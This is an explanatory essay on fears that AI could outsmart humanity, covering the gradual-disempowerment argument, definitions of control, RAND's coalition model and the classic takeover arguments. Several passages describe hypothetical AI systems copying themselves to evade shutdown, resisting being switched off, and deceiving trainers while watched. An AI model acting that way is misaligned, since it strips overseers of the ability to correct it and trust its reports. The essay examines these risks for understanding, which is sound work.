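# Fears that AI could outsmart humanity, and the slippery-slope argument for gradual loss of control

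## The fear and where it came from

Some people fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will outthink humanity and that people will then lose the power to decide their own future. In the worst case, people hand a piece of thinking to a machine because it does it better or more cheaply, then hand over another piece, and then many more. The machines act faster than anyone can follow, so nobody checks their work closely, and people fall out of practice at the things they no longer do. When something goes badly wrong, people cannot take the work back, because they have forgotten how to do it and everything they depend on runs through the machines. Some versions end with human extinction, others with people living on in a world they do not run.

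This story combines two claims. The first is that AI systems could become better than people at thinking, including the thinking needed to win a conflict. The second is that people could give up control in small steps, each of which looked sensible at the time. Either claim could be true without the other. Builders who got a machine's aims right might keep control of it even if it were far cleverer than they are, and a society could come to depend on quite stupid machines so heavily that it could not manage without them. But the claims do support each other, since better machines give people stronger reasons to hand work over.

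In NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, an interview of November 2026, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell said that people could lose control either quickly or slowly. In his slow version, an office worker teaches an AI system to do his job and then loses it, and the same thing happens at every level of companies and governments. People who do less thinking get worse at it and rely on the machines more. In his fast version, powerful machines treat humans as a threat and destroy them, perhaps by cutting off the sun's radiation for a few days. Nobody knows whether this is physically possible, whereas the slow version starts from things that offices already do.

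Some people in the AI industry share the fear. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, wrote in November 2026 that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) presented two opposing views. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns against building AI far smarter than humans, expects such a system to go catastrophically wrong if companies build it with current methods. He said the median AI researcher in one survey put the chance that the technology kills everyone at around 10%. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks that talk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown, and that the biggest danger is a few owners controlling the AI through which everyone gets information.

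### Butler, Turing and Wiener

The fear is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863, *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" by Samuel Butler, who later became a novelist. It applied the theory of evolution to machines such as steam engines and watches. Butler argued that machines had developed from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, far faster than any animal had evolved. People did the selecting by keeping and improving the machines that served them. They were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, which Butler thought would one day be to machines what intellect has been to humans. He concluded that people were making their own successors. He expected humans to become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and to be treated well because machines would still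 need people to feed, repair and build them.

Butler was mocking, and he closed by demanding the destruction of every machine on earth. But he also argued that if readers reply that this is impossible, they have proved that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". Butler added two ideas that later writers kept. Control can pass to machines "day by day", without any hostile act, and people can test whether it has passed by asking whether they could still give the machines up. This test is too broad. No large city could give up its sewers, but people still control them because engineers can repair, reroute and redesign them. Dependence becomes a loss of control only when people can no longer correct the thing they depend on.

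Butler's machines had strength but could not think. *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) is about what would follow if machines could think. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out much of the theory of computing, gave it as a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. He expected intellectuals to resist thinking machines for fear of losing their jobs. He argued that the machines would soon surpass human powers, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*, which grew out of the 1863 letter.

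Turing added a reason why machines would surpass humans in thought. He gave almost no reason why this should put them in charge, and connected the two claims with only the word "therefore". Later writers have tried to supply a reason, including his wartime colleague I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion".

Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) began with the people who had dismissed Butler. They held that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers did not put in, so a machine must always stay under its makers' control. Wiener answered with the example of a checkers program that adjusted its own strategy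 by studying the record of its past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

Wiener's main argument concerned speed. People control a machine through feedback. They see what it is doing, work out what that means, and act, all of which takes time. If the machine finishes its task before they understand what it is doing, an off switch does not help, because they do not know they should press it. Wiener compared them to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he gets no feedback about the position of his limbs. A slow process can do the same damage. If the owner of a bottle factory sets its machines to produce as many bottles as possible, he may go bankrupt on unsold stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

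The danger Wiener described does not require a machine cleverer than its owner, because machines can surpass people in carrying out tasks without surpassing human intelligence. His work therefore matters for the gradual version of the fear, while Turing's matters more for the sudden one. Wiener concluded that where people cannot step in quickly enough, they should make sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He did not think that intelligence and obedience combine easily. A slave owner wants a slave who is both clever and subservient, he wrote, but complete cleverness and complete subservience do not go together.

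The "flash crash" of 2010 is a later example of the kind of case Wiener described. Automated trading programs set off a trillion-dollar fall in share prices within about 36 minutes. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (Whittlestone and Clarke, 2022) attributes the crash to insufficient oversight and warns that a similar spiral between automated weapons could be worse, because no authority over both sides exists to impose a failsafe. The crash supports Wiener's point about speed, but it gives less support to Butler, because people could still change the market's rules afterwards.

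### AI systems in late 2026

People today worry about *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train these models on enormous amounts of text and other data, and a single model can then draft a contract, translate a poem, write software or work on a mathematical problem. A model used as a chatbot only produces answers, and a person decides what to do with them. An *AI agent* is a model that uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor to carry out tasks of many steps with little human input. An agent can book the travel and hotel that a chatbot would only suggest, and the money may be gone by the time the traveller spots a mistake.

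OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update published in November, tracks how often agents complete the company's own research tasks unaided. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, again with much uncertainty.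 Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

AI agents do much worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. For *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR had models design new tests of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

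The best-known measure of AI progress, the *time horizon*, also needs careful interpretation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an agent should complete with a given reliability, such as half the time. In METR's original chart, the figure has doubled about every four months. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that agents handle far shorter tasks in real work than such charts imply, and that the gap between forecast and reality is widening.

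Naam's criticism counts against forecasts of machines that will soon outsmart everyone. It is a weaker objection to the worry about small handovers, because people delegate to agents before the agents are reliable. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September, while agents still failed at more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks.

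### Four basic terms

*Delegation* means letting an AI system do a task or make a decision that a person used to handle. A dentist delegates when she lets an AI system answer patients' emails asking for appointments. She can hand over all, part or none of the task. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) collects more than thirty statements of what controlling AI involves, including the principle that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems".

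*Oversight* means that people check what an AI system does and have the power to correct or stop it. The dentist's receptionist oversees the system if he reads each reply before it goes out. If he approves two hundred replies unread, the office has lost oversight even though a person is still involved. Whittlestone and Clarke doubt that oversight can work at all when a system decides too quickly for people to follow or in ways they cannot understand.

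*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what people want. If the dentist's system is told to keep the appointment book full, it might call in patients for check-ups they do not need. It would do so without ill will, because its instruction left out part of what the dentist meant, much as in Wiener's bottle factory. Some writers also call institutions misaligned. A familiar case is a school that drills pupils for the exam and stops teaching them the subject.

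An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The second part matters most for gradual loss of control, which people may well survive. Such a loss would resemble a life sentence without parole, in which the prisoner may live in fair comfort but can no longer shape the rest of his life. Even a terrible war or depression is not an existential catastrophe if humanity recovers from it.

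### How the gradual version reached the public

News reports have mostly covered the sudden version of the fear. In *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Brown (2026) reported for Scripps News in September that some people in the industry think AI could exterminate humanity within the decade. The gradual version reached fewer readers, although the computer scientist Bill Joy presented a form of it to magazine readers in 2000. Eisenpress (2024) wrote a short account, *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It describes companies that must appoint AI managers or lose to rivals that do, and political parties that must let AI shape their strategy or lose elections. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave the idea its fullest academic treatment and the name that journalists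 now use.

On October 19, 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* brought the slippery-slope argument to a general audience. Shaun Raviv, the reporter, asked readers to imagine that they run a firm called Hammer Co. A technology company starts selling robots and AI agents that make and market hammers faster and more cheaply than people can. The readers know their workers' families and do not want to dismiss anyone. But a competitor buys the robots, most customers want the cheapest hammer, and Hammer Co. must do the same or close. Raviv then asked readers to picture the same choice in every company and every job. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told him that people then lose the skills they no longer practise, and that when the system breaks, nobody is left who can fix it.

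Raviv applied the example to government. Jan Kulveit pointed out that states need citizens to pay taxes and fight, and he expects states to be less democratic when they no longer need their citizens. Jay Chooi, whose company Robocurve measures the abilities of robots, said that the public has heard of rogue AI breaking into data centres but does not realise that AI could take over by doing what its makers intend, "which is automating everything".

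The hammer story explains well why a decent employer might replace his staff against his own wishes. But it assumes that the robots never make mistakes, though the agents OpenAI measured the same month did, and that society leaves the rules of competition unchanged. Mitchell proposes changing those rules. She wants developers and employers to build in "strategic friction", fixed points at which the work stops until a person has dealt with it. This friction takes time and money, so Hammer Co. could afford it only if its competitor had to accept it too.

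## What it means to lose control

The owner of a hammer factory could replace every worker with robots and still decide what the factory makes, what it charges and whether it stays open. He would give up control over how the robots make each hammer but keep control over the business. To judge whether he has lost anything important, we first have to define control.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that people who warn about losing control to AI often fail to define it. The usual definitions describe a failure to constrain an AI system. Chin and colleagues start instead from what people want, and define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and attain them reliably. A farmer may control his field well enough to bring in a great harvest, but he will still go hungry if he cannot cook. The definition excludes outcomes that depend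 on luck, such as winning the lottery, and things that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise.

Being in control takes four things. A delivery company, for example, must be able to set and change its goals, such as by sending parcels by rail after a storm closes the road. It needs a working control loop, the cycle of observing, deciding and acting that Wiener described. It also needs enough different responses to cope with whatever happens, which the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called *requisite variety*. A company with one lorry would lack this variety in the week before Christmas. Finally, the goals of the people and machines doing the work must fit the company's own. A driver paid per parcel may toss parcels over garden fences to save time.

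On this account, people can lose control because of AI even if no AI gains it. If swindlers flood a court with fake AI-generated evidence, the judges can no longer tell true from false in time. They have lost control over whether their verdicts are fair, although no AI system runs the court. Chin and colleagues conclude that AI systems far below superintelligence can cause such losses of control, and that this has been possible for a long time.

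That conclusion also shows how broad the definition is. By this definition, a family whose boiler cannot keep the house warm in a blizzard has lost control of the temperature, though this is no threat to humanity. The definition becomes useful only when it also specifies whose control is at stake and over which goals.

People who lower their goals pose a harder problem. If people came to want only what machines already give them, they would reach every goal they set and would seem to be in full control. The definition partly addresses this, because if the machines would feed these people no matter what they did, they would not control whether they ate. Chin and colleagues also count it as a failure when someone swaps a good goal for one that threatens what he wanted more, as when a man who watches extremist videos quits his job to join an extremist group. But this answer works only while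 his higher goals stay the same. If those change too, the definition gives no reason to say that he has lost anything, and one has to judge which goals are worth having.

### Levels of control

Goals come in levels. Operational goals are everyday steps, such as choosing which road a lorry takes. Tactical goals are medium-term plans, such as next month's delivery routes, and strategic goals set a long-term direction, such as which countries to serve. Chin and colleagues place ideals above these, as the reasons for having the other goals. The level also depends on whose perspective you take. Hiring one driver is routine for the company, but taking the job may be one of the driver's biggest decisions that year.

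People can lose control at a low level and keep it at a higher one. A delivery company does not decide how its driver steers or in what order he unloads the boxes, but it can still deliver its parcels on time. A shepherd with a dog can move a whole flock without controlling each sheep. Giving up some low-level control may even help at the higher level, an effect the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci calls the "control paradox". If a firm dictates every step to its researchers, they may never find the solution it hired them to find.

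Chin and colleagues also put this in symbols, where *g* is a goal and *s* is a system, meaning whatever someone uses to reach the goal. They write *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes if the goal is plausible and the system is reliable enough to reach it. Someone is in control of *g* if *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes for at least one system available to them. They can therefore be in control of *g* without being in control of *h*, even if *h* is one of the steps towards *g*. Losing control of *h* makes them lose control of *g* only if every remaining way to reach *g* requires *h*.

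The danger of handing control to AI depends on how many other ways of reaching their goals people have kept. A tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport can take another road and still catch her flight. If it is too late for that, she can book a later flight and still have most of her holiday. But if she refuses to leave her original route, she misses both the flight and the holiday. A society might be unable to change its plan. If AI systems ran all the lorries that bring food to a city, and nobody could organise deliveries without them, losing control of the lorries would also mean losing control of the city's food supply.

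Whether control has been lost also depends on whose goals one considers. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) takes the developers' perspective, defining loss of control as occurring when an AI system's developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what it does. By this definition, a company that steers its AI perfectly has lost no control, even if it uses the AI to run everyone else's lives. This is what LeCun fears from a few powerful owners. The public would have lost control to other people, and better methods of steering AI would not restore it.

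Control is also different from alignment. Uuk and colleagues argue that a system that robustly pursues what its developers intend will stay under their control, but that developers might also control a misaligned system with enough safety measures. Similarly, a bank could trust an honest cashier without supervision. It could also keep a cashier who would steal if he could from doing so by counting the till every evening and keeping a camera on him, but only for as long as those measures work.

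### Active and passive loss

The 2025 International AI Safety Report, written for governments by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, distinguished active from passive loss of control. In an active loss, an AI system evades or resists human oversight. For example, a system might learn that engineers plan to switch it off and copy itself to a server they don't know about. A system might behave this way because its training went wrong or because somebody built it to.

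In a passive loss, people hand over important decisions to AI because their competitors do or because they trust it, and the decisions then become too complex or opaque for anyone to check. Imagine a bank whose AI sets the terms of every loan by weighing thousands of details about each customer. After a few years, no employee can say why it turned a customer down, or whether it was right to. The AI doesn't resist correction, but the staff don't know which decisions to correct.

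An active loss of control need not be sudden, nor a passive one gradual, though people often picture them that way. An AI system could resist its overseers in small ways for years. The bank could gradually give up its knowledge of lending, then discover in a single afternoon that its AI had lent billions to firms that cannot repay.

Researchers studying current systems have mostly looked for signs of active loss. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of traits that would help an AI system escape control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, in systems available up to mid-2025. They judged that the evidence made loss of control "weakly plausible", which was a grade for the evidence and not a probability. The grade was low mainly because the studies used artificial tests that may not show how systems behave in real use. The review left out passive loss, which such tests would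 probably miss anyway because it depends as much on what the bank's employees stop doing as on what the model does.

It is unclear how much delegation amounts to a passive loss of control. Yampolskiy distinguished four kinds of control. For example, a traveller might ask an AI assistant for the cheapest flight to Rome. Under *explicit* control, the assistant follows the request literally and books a flight with a 19-hour wait in Warsaw. Under *implicit* control, it uses common sense and ignores absurd routes. Under what Uuk and colleagues call *intention-based* control, it also works out what the traveller is trying to do and picks a flight that arrives before her sister's wedding. Under *delegated* control, it books the trip before she asks, because it expects her to approve.

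Yampolskiy argued that literal obedience is unsafe and that complete delegation is a loss of control, so people have to trade safety against control somewhere in between. On Chin and colleagues' account, someone who delegates completely can keep some control. The traveller has given up the choice of flight, but if she can cancel the booking or dismiss the assistant, she still controls whether she goes to Rome. She loses that control too if she stops looking at her bookings, or if the airlines sell tickets only to AI assistants.

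### How bad, and for how long

Losses of control also differ in degree. Stix and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Uuk and colleagues, graded them by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm. A *deviation* is mild and short, as when an AI agent orders 400 boxes of paper instead of four and the office sends them back. A *bounded* loss of control is severe, but people can end it. For example, an AI system might black out a region for two days before engineers restore the power. A *strict* loss of control is both severe and persistent. In the blackout example, the engineers could not regain control of the grid, and the AI would keep cutting power to homes.

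These three degrees leave out losses that are mild but persistent. Suppose every employer in a country uses the same AI system to sort job applications, and the system slightly undervalues people who changed careers. No applicant suffers much, but applicants can't avoid the system by applying elsewhere, and nobody gets around to correcting it. The gradual version of the fear starts with losses like this. Each is too small to alarm anyone, but together they could become severe after people have lost the means to reverse them.

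A loss of control can be total but temporary, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) separates how much influence people have at a given moment, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the probability that they lose it for good. A patient under anaesthetic cannot set any goals, so his influence is close to 0, but he will almost certainly regain it when he wakes up a few hours later. Conversely, the people of a country might still settle most questions themselves while dismantling the courts, skills and institutions they would need to correct a mistake. They would have a lot of influence today but a high probability of losing it permanently.

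People can depend on AI without losing control of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* holds that people can have meaningful influence without supervising everything an AI system does, as long as they can shape its important goals, challenge its decisions and change the arrangements that govern it. The existential concern begins when they permanently lose these powers.

### The RAND model

If people lose control through thousands of small handovers, they need a way to measure how much control they have lost. Mathematician Alvin Moon and policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND, an American research institute, propose one in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026). Their model draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions.

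The central notion is a *decisive coalition*, a set of members who can settle a question if they agree, whatever the others want. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if it would stop being decisive once any member left. In a bank's loan committee of five people who decide by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten of them. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how the decisive coalitions are distributed, how many members the minimal ones have, and who those members are. They describe three ways AI can change these coalitions.

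- *Human disenfranchisement* removes people from decisions. If the bank lets an AI system do some of the committee's work and cuts the committee to three people, two of them can now settle every loan. The minimal coalition has shrunk from three people to two.
- *AI enfranchisement* makes AI systems members of the deciding group. If AI systems take two of the five seats, only one of the ten trios consists entirely of people. If they take three seats, people can no longer form a majority on their own, and the three AI systems can outvote them.
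- *AI agenda control* leaves the votes alone and changes what people vote on. All five people keep their seats, but an AI system decides which applications reach them.

Counting seats alone does not reveal agenda control, because every minimal coalition still consists of three people. Detecting it also requires checking which outcomes the coalition can bring about. Even if all five members agree, they cannot grant a loan to an applicant whose file never arrives. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people do not know about the options the AI has left out.

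The main formal result is that the erosion has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition decides every question. The committee would have reached this state if the same three AI systems settled every loan and no other vote ever mattered. Moon and Boudreaux want organisations to monitor how far they are from this state, which they treat as the point where the erosion becomes irreversible. But a country under one human dictator fits the same description, so the end state means a loss of control to AI only if AI systems make up the coalition. The mathematics of coalitions also does not imply that the state is permanent, since people have overthrown many dictators. Boudreaux expects it to be permanent for reasons outside the model, such as the skills that people would have lost by then.

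Few organisations could list all their decisive coalitions, so Boudreaux suggests tracking simpler warning signs: how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI is allowed to make. He cares more about the trend than about any single figure.

The override rate is the hardest of these to interpret. If a bank's employees used to reject 10% of an AI's recommendations and now reject 1%, the AI may have improved, or the employees may have stopped reading. The bank could find out by planting recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many employees catch. Even employees who catch them all might be unable to do the work without the AI. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations also test whether they could restore human decision-making. RAND is still developing its own tests, which it calls agency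 audits.

### When an AI writes the shortlist

A small calculation, which is not part of the RAND model, can illustrate how much of a decision a person might lose to agenda control. Suppose a woman is looking for a flat and 100 are on the market. An AI system cuts the list to three, and she picks one.

Information theory measures a choice in *bits*. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of options, so choosing one of *n* equally likely options takes log₂(*n*) bits. Picking one flat out of 100 takes log₂(100) ≈ 6.64 bits, and picking one out of three takes log₂(3) ≈ 1.58 bits. The woman has therefore supplied about 24% of the choice and the AI the other 76%, although she made the final decision and may feel it was entirely hers.

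Her share shrinks as the number of options grows. If the AI picks three flats out of 10,000, she supplies about 12% of the choice. If it shows her a single flat, she can only say yes or no, which contributes at most one bit of information, and none if she always says yes.

The count's most important omission is who set the AI's criteria. If she told it to drop every flat above her budget or more than ten minutes from a station, much of the AI's 76% belongs to her. If the company behind the AI told it to favour landlords who pay a commission, the part due to that instruction belongs to the company. The count also assumes that all 100 flats were equally likely choices, when she might have ruled out 80 at a glance. And her share is 24% whether the three flats differ greatly or are identical units on one corridor.

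Her control also depends on whether she can change the list. If she can see the 97 rejected flats and ask why the AI dropped them, she can correct it, and she has much more control than we would conclude from the 24% alone. Similarly, Boudreaux writes down his own ideas before he asks an AI model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

### A passenger, a manager and a patient

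An airline passenger delegates the flying without losing control of her journey. For eight hours she cannot steer the plane, stop it or get off, but she chose to go to Lima, the airline will very probably get her there, and she can fly with another airline next time. It makes little difference if an autopilot does most of the flying, as long as the pilots can take over.

A plane passenger is safe only because other people stay in control on her behalf. On Air France Flight 447, ice crystals blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the crew lost control of the aircraft, and everyone on board died. Investigators could then work out what had happened, and airlines could make later flights safer. A society that hands its decisions to AI is more vulnerable than a single passenger, because it has no crew or investigators outside it to step in.

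The second case is a manager at an insurance company who approves every claim decision that an AI system makes. He is formally in charge, since no decision takes effect without his signature. Chin and colleagues call what a system can do its intrinsic variety, and what it will do in practice its effective variety. The manager can reject a decision but never does, so his effective variety is a single response, approval.

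Whether a reviewer who approves all of an AI's decisions on claims has lost control depends on why he approves them. If he checks 20 claims thoroughly each week and finds no mistakes, he is still overseeing the AI, and he would notice if it got worse. If he has six seconds for each claim, he cannot notice anything, and the company has given him an impossible task. He has then lost control of the claims, and so has the company, unless somebody else audits the results.

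The third case is a patient who follows her doctor's advice without understanding it. Her doctor practises agenda control by mentioning only two or three of dozens of treatments. The patient still has not lost control, because she set the goal of getting well, can refuse any treatment, and can get a second opinion. If she falls into a coma, she can no longer set goals, so she loses control until she wakes up, even if her doctors treat her exactly as she would have wished.

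A patient could keep control of her treatment even if an AI system replaced her doctor, as long as she could still refuse its advice and get an independent second opinion. If every doctor in the country consulted the same AI, a second opinion would only repeat the first. She could still refuse treatment, but she would have no way to find out whether she should.

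## The argument that smarter and faster machines would defeat us

The manager who signs every insurance claim unread has lost control of the claims, but nobody took it from him. People who fear a sudden takeover expect AI systems to act against human resistance and win. They differ over the details, but most of them reason roughly like this:

1. AI systems will come to far exceed human ability.
2. Some of these systems will have aims that people did not intend.
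3. Those aims will conflict with human control.
4. People will not be able to correct the systems in time.
5. So people will lose control, perhaps fatally.

The argument fails if any of its four premises is false. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, sorts the ways this could happen into four "survival stories". In a *technical plateau*, scientific obstacles keep AI from ever becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity. In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans research into AI that powerful. Either story would make the first premise false. In the *alignment* story, powerful systems have goals that give them no reason to destroy people, so the second or third premise is false. In the *oversight* story, people reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems, so the fourth is false.

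Critics often dismiss stories of AI destroying humanity as speculative. Cappelen and colleagues reply that these critics must then believe some story of how humanity survives, which may be just as speculative. The reply is only partly fair. A homeowner can expect his house to be standing next year without knowing whether the smoke alarm or the fire brigade would save it, because he knows that houses rarely burn down. But critics of the AI argument cannot rely on experience in the same way, because nobody has a record of how societies fared after they built machines smarter than themselves.

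### Machines that design better machines

I. J. Good gave the classic argument for the first premise in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

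Whether this process speeds up depends on how quickly the design work gets harder. Suppose each machine designs a successor that works twice as fast, and the first design takes 12 months. If the work gets no harder, the next design takes six months and the one after that three, and the whole series fits within 24 months. If each design takes twice as much work as the last, every one takes 12 months and progress stays steady. If each takes three times as much, the first three designs take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down. Good assumed something like the first case. The estimated speed-up at Anthropic, most of it due to AI, suggests that the feedback exists, but it does not show which case applies.

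Some philosophers doubt that "far more intelligent than humans" has a definite meaning. Intelligence includes learning, planning, using language and much else, and a machine could improve at each without gaining one general power that grows without limit. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the argument doesn't need such a power. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), pointed out that a mind that had ordinary human thoughts a trillion times faster would be formidable. Millions of AI systems with only human ability could also be dangerous if people had put them in charge of much of the economy and the weapons.

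The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have far more power than people did 10,000 years ago, with much the same brains, because they have better tools, knowledge and institutions. On this view, a highly intelligent system could still have little power if people limited its access. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to adopt AI over decades, which would give people time to decide how much access each system gets.

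Believers in the argument reply that a clever prisoner may talk a guard into opening the door, and that an AI system connected to the internet can earn money and hire people. They could add that a society that depends on AI will already have handed over much of the power. The objection shows that ability alone does not make a system dangerous, but this is reassuring only if people actually withhold access, and companies make money by granting it.

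A ban would be the surest way of withholding it. Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles to a ban. People do not agree that AI threatens humanity's existence, governments and companies could gain a great deal from more capable systems, and a developer who stops alone still faces the danger that its rivals create. A bad accident might change people's minds, if AI clearly caused it and no small repair would have prevented it. Safety research could therefore make a ban less likely. If engineers stop an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030, they save the city but may also prevent the shock that would have led to a ban before someone built a far more dangerous system in 2040. Cappelen and colleagues want researchers to plan how to turn accidents and near misses into lasting rules, though they do not conclude that people should let accidents happen. Those rules would have to go much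 further than the training pauses of 2026.

### Aims that nobody chose

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be wise enough to want good things. His best-known example is a superintelligent machine that wants only to make paperclips. The thesis establishes that a brilliant machine could have a terrible aim, but not that anyone will build one.

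Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, try to close this gap in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers grow AI systems more than they design them. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well, but nobody can tell from the numbers what the system aims to do. They compare this to evolution, which favoured human ancestors who sought energy-rich food. Humans now love sweetness so much that they have invented sweeteners with almost no energy.

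In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky describes one way training could go wrong. In his sense of the word, the chess computer Deep Blue "aimed" for checkmate because it worked out where its possible moves would lead and picked the ones that led to checkmate. Such an aim requires no feelings. Suppose a person marks 100 of an AI system's answers and is mistaken about five of the questions. A system that always tells the truth gets 95 good marks, while one that says whatever the marker believes gets all 100, so training favours the second system. If developers notice a deception, they can train the system out of it, but they will go on rewarding the deceptions they miss. Karnofsky assumes for simplicity that developers take no special measures against this problem, so his argument leaves open whether they could overcome it.

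Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, doubts that small errors in an AI's aims would be disastrous. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) points out that people also differ in their values, so an AI whose values fell within the human range would be no worse a ruler than some other human. She compares learning values to learning faces. A child who draws a face from memory may leave out the nose, but an image generator that has learned from many photographs almost never does. An AI that learned human values from many examples might also get them nearly right.

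Grace herself notes that the comparison would fail for a system that understood what its trainers wanted but acted accordingly only until it was free to pursue some other aim. Anyone can see whether a face has a nose, but an honest system and a deceptive one behave alike while people are watching, so no amount of good behavior then would prove that the trainers had the honest one.

### Why the aims would lead to conflict

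An unintended aim might be harmless, but Bostrom expects trouble because very different aims call for the same means, an idea known as *instrumental convergence*. A system that proves theorems and a system that sells shoes would both achieve more with extra computers and money, and neither would achieve anything once switched off. Either might therefore seek resources and resist being switched off without hating people or enjoying power. Uuk and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Turner and others that, for agents that learn from rewards, most possible rewards make it best to keep many options open. The proof concerns agents that choose perfectly, and real systems may fall well short of that.

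Cappelen and colleagues add that companies will want AI workers that help them beat competitors, so developers will deliberately build systems that serve some people against others. Harmless systems may also be replaced. If one flew off into space to study mathematics, its makers would build another that stayed and worked.

Grace objects that "goal-directed" covers a wide range of machines, from a thermostat to a *utility maximiser*, which always takes the action that scores highest on a fixed measure of how good the outcome is. If a utility maximiser's only goal were to keep a room at 68°F, it might buy research, influence the culture and build a mining empire to do so. No physical system can be a perfect utility maximiser, because the calculations are too large, and many useful machines could be far from one. Grace imagines a machine that tidies a house using a huge number of fixed responses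 to what it finds there. It would never look for strange new ways to tidy the house or try to become more goal-directed.

The argument may use "aim" in two senses. Companies will surely build systems with aims if that means systems that can run a warehouse or book a holiday. But conflict with humanity follows only if having an aim means, more strongly, being ready to take any route that works. Grace doubts that there is demand for systems like that. Employers usually prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways, and buyers of AI might feel the same.

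But buyers of AI also want results without having to plan every step, which pushes developers toward systems that pursue goals. Grace described a future in which people mostly wanted systems that turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about in the world. The AI agents of 2026 do not fit that description. Her deeper point still holds, because nobody knows how strongly a system must pursue its aims before it threatens everyone.

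### Reaction distance and braking distance

A driver who sees a child run into the road travels some distance before his foot reaches the brake, and then some more while the car slows down. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* uses this comparison to explain why people might fail to correct AI systems in time ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). A car that travels at speed *v*, with a driver who needs time *t* to react and brakes that slow it at rate *a*, stops after a distance of

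*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*.

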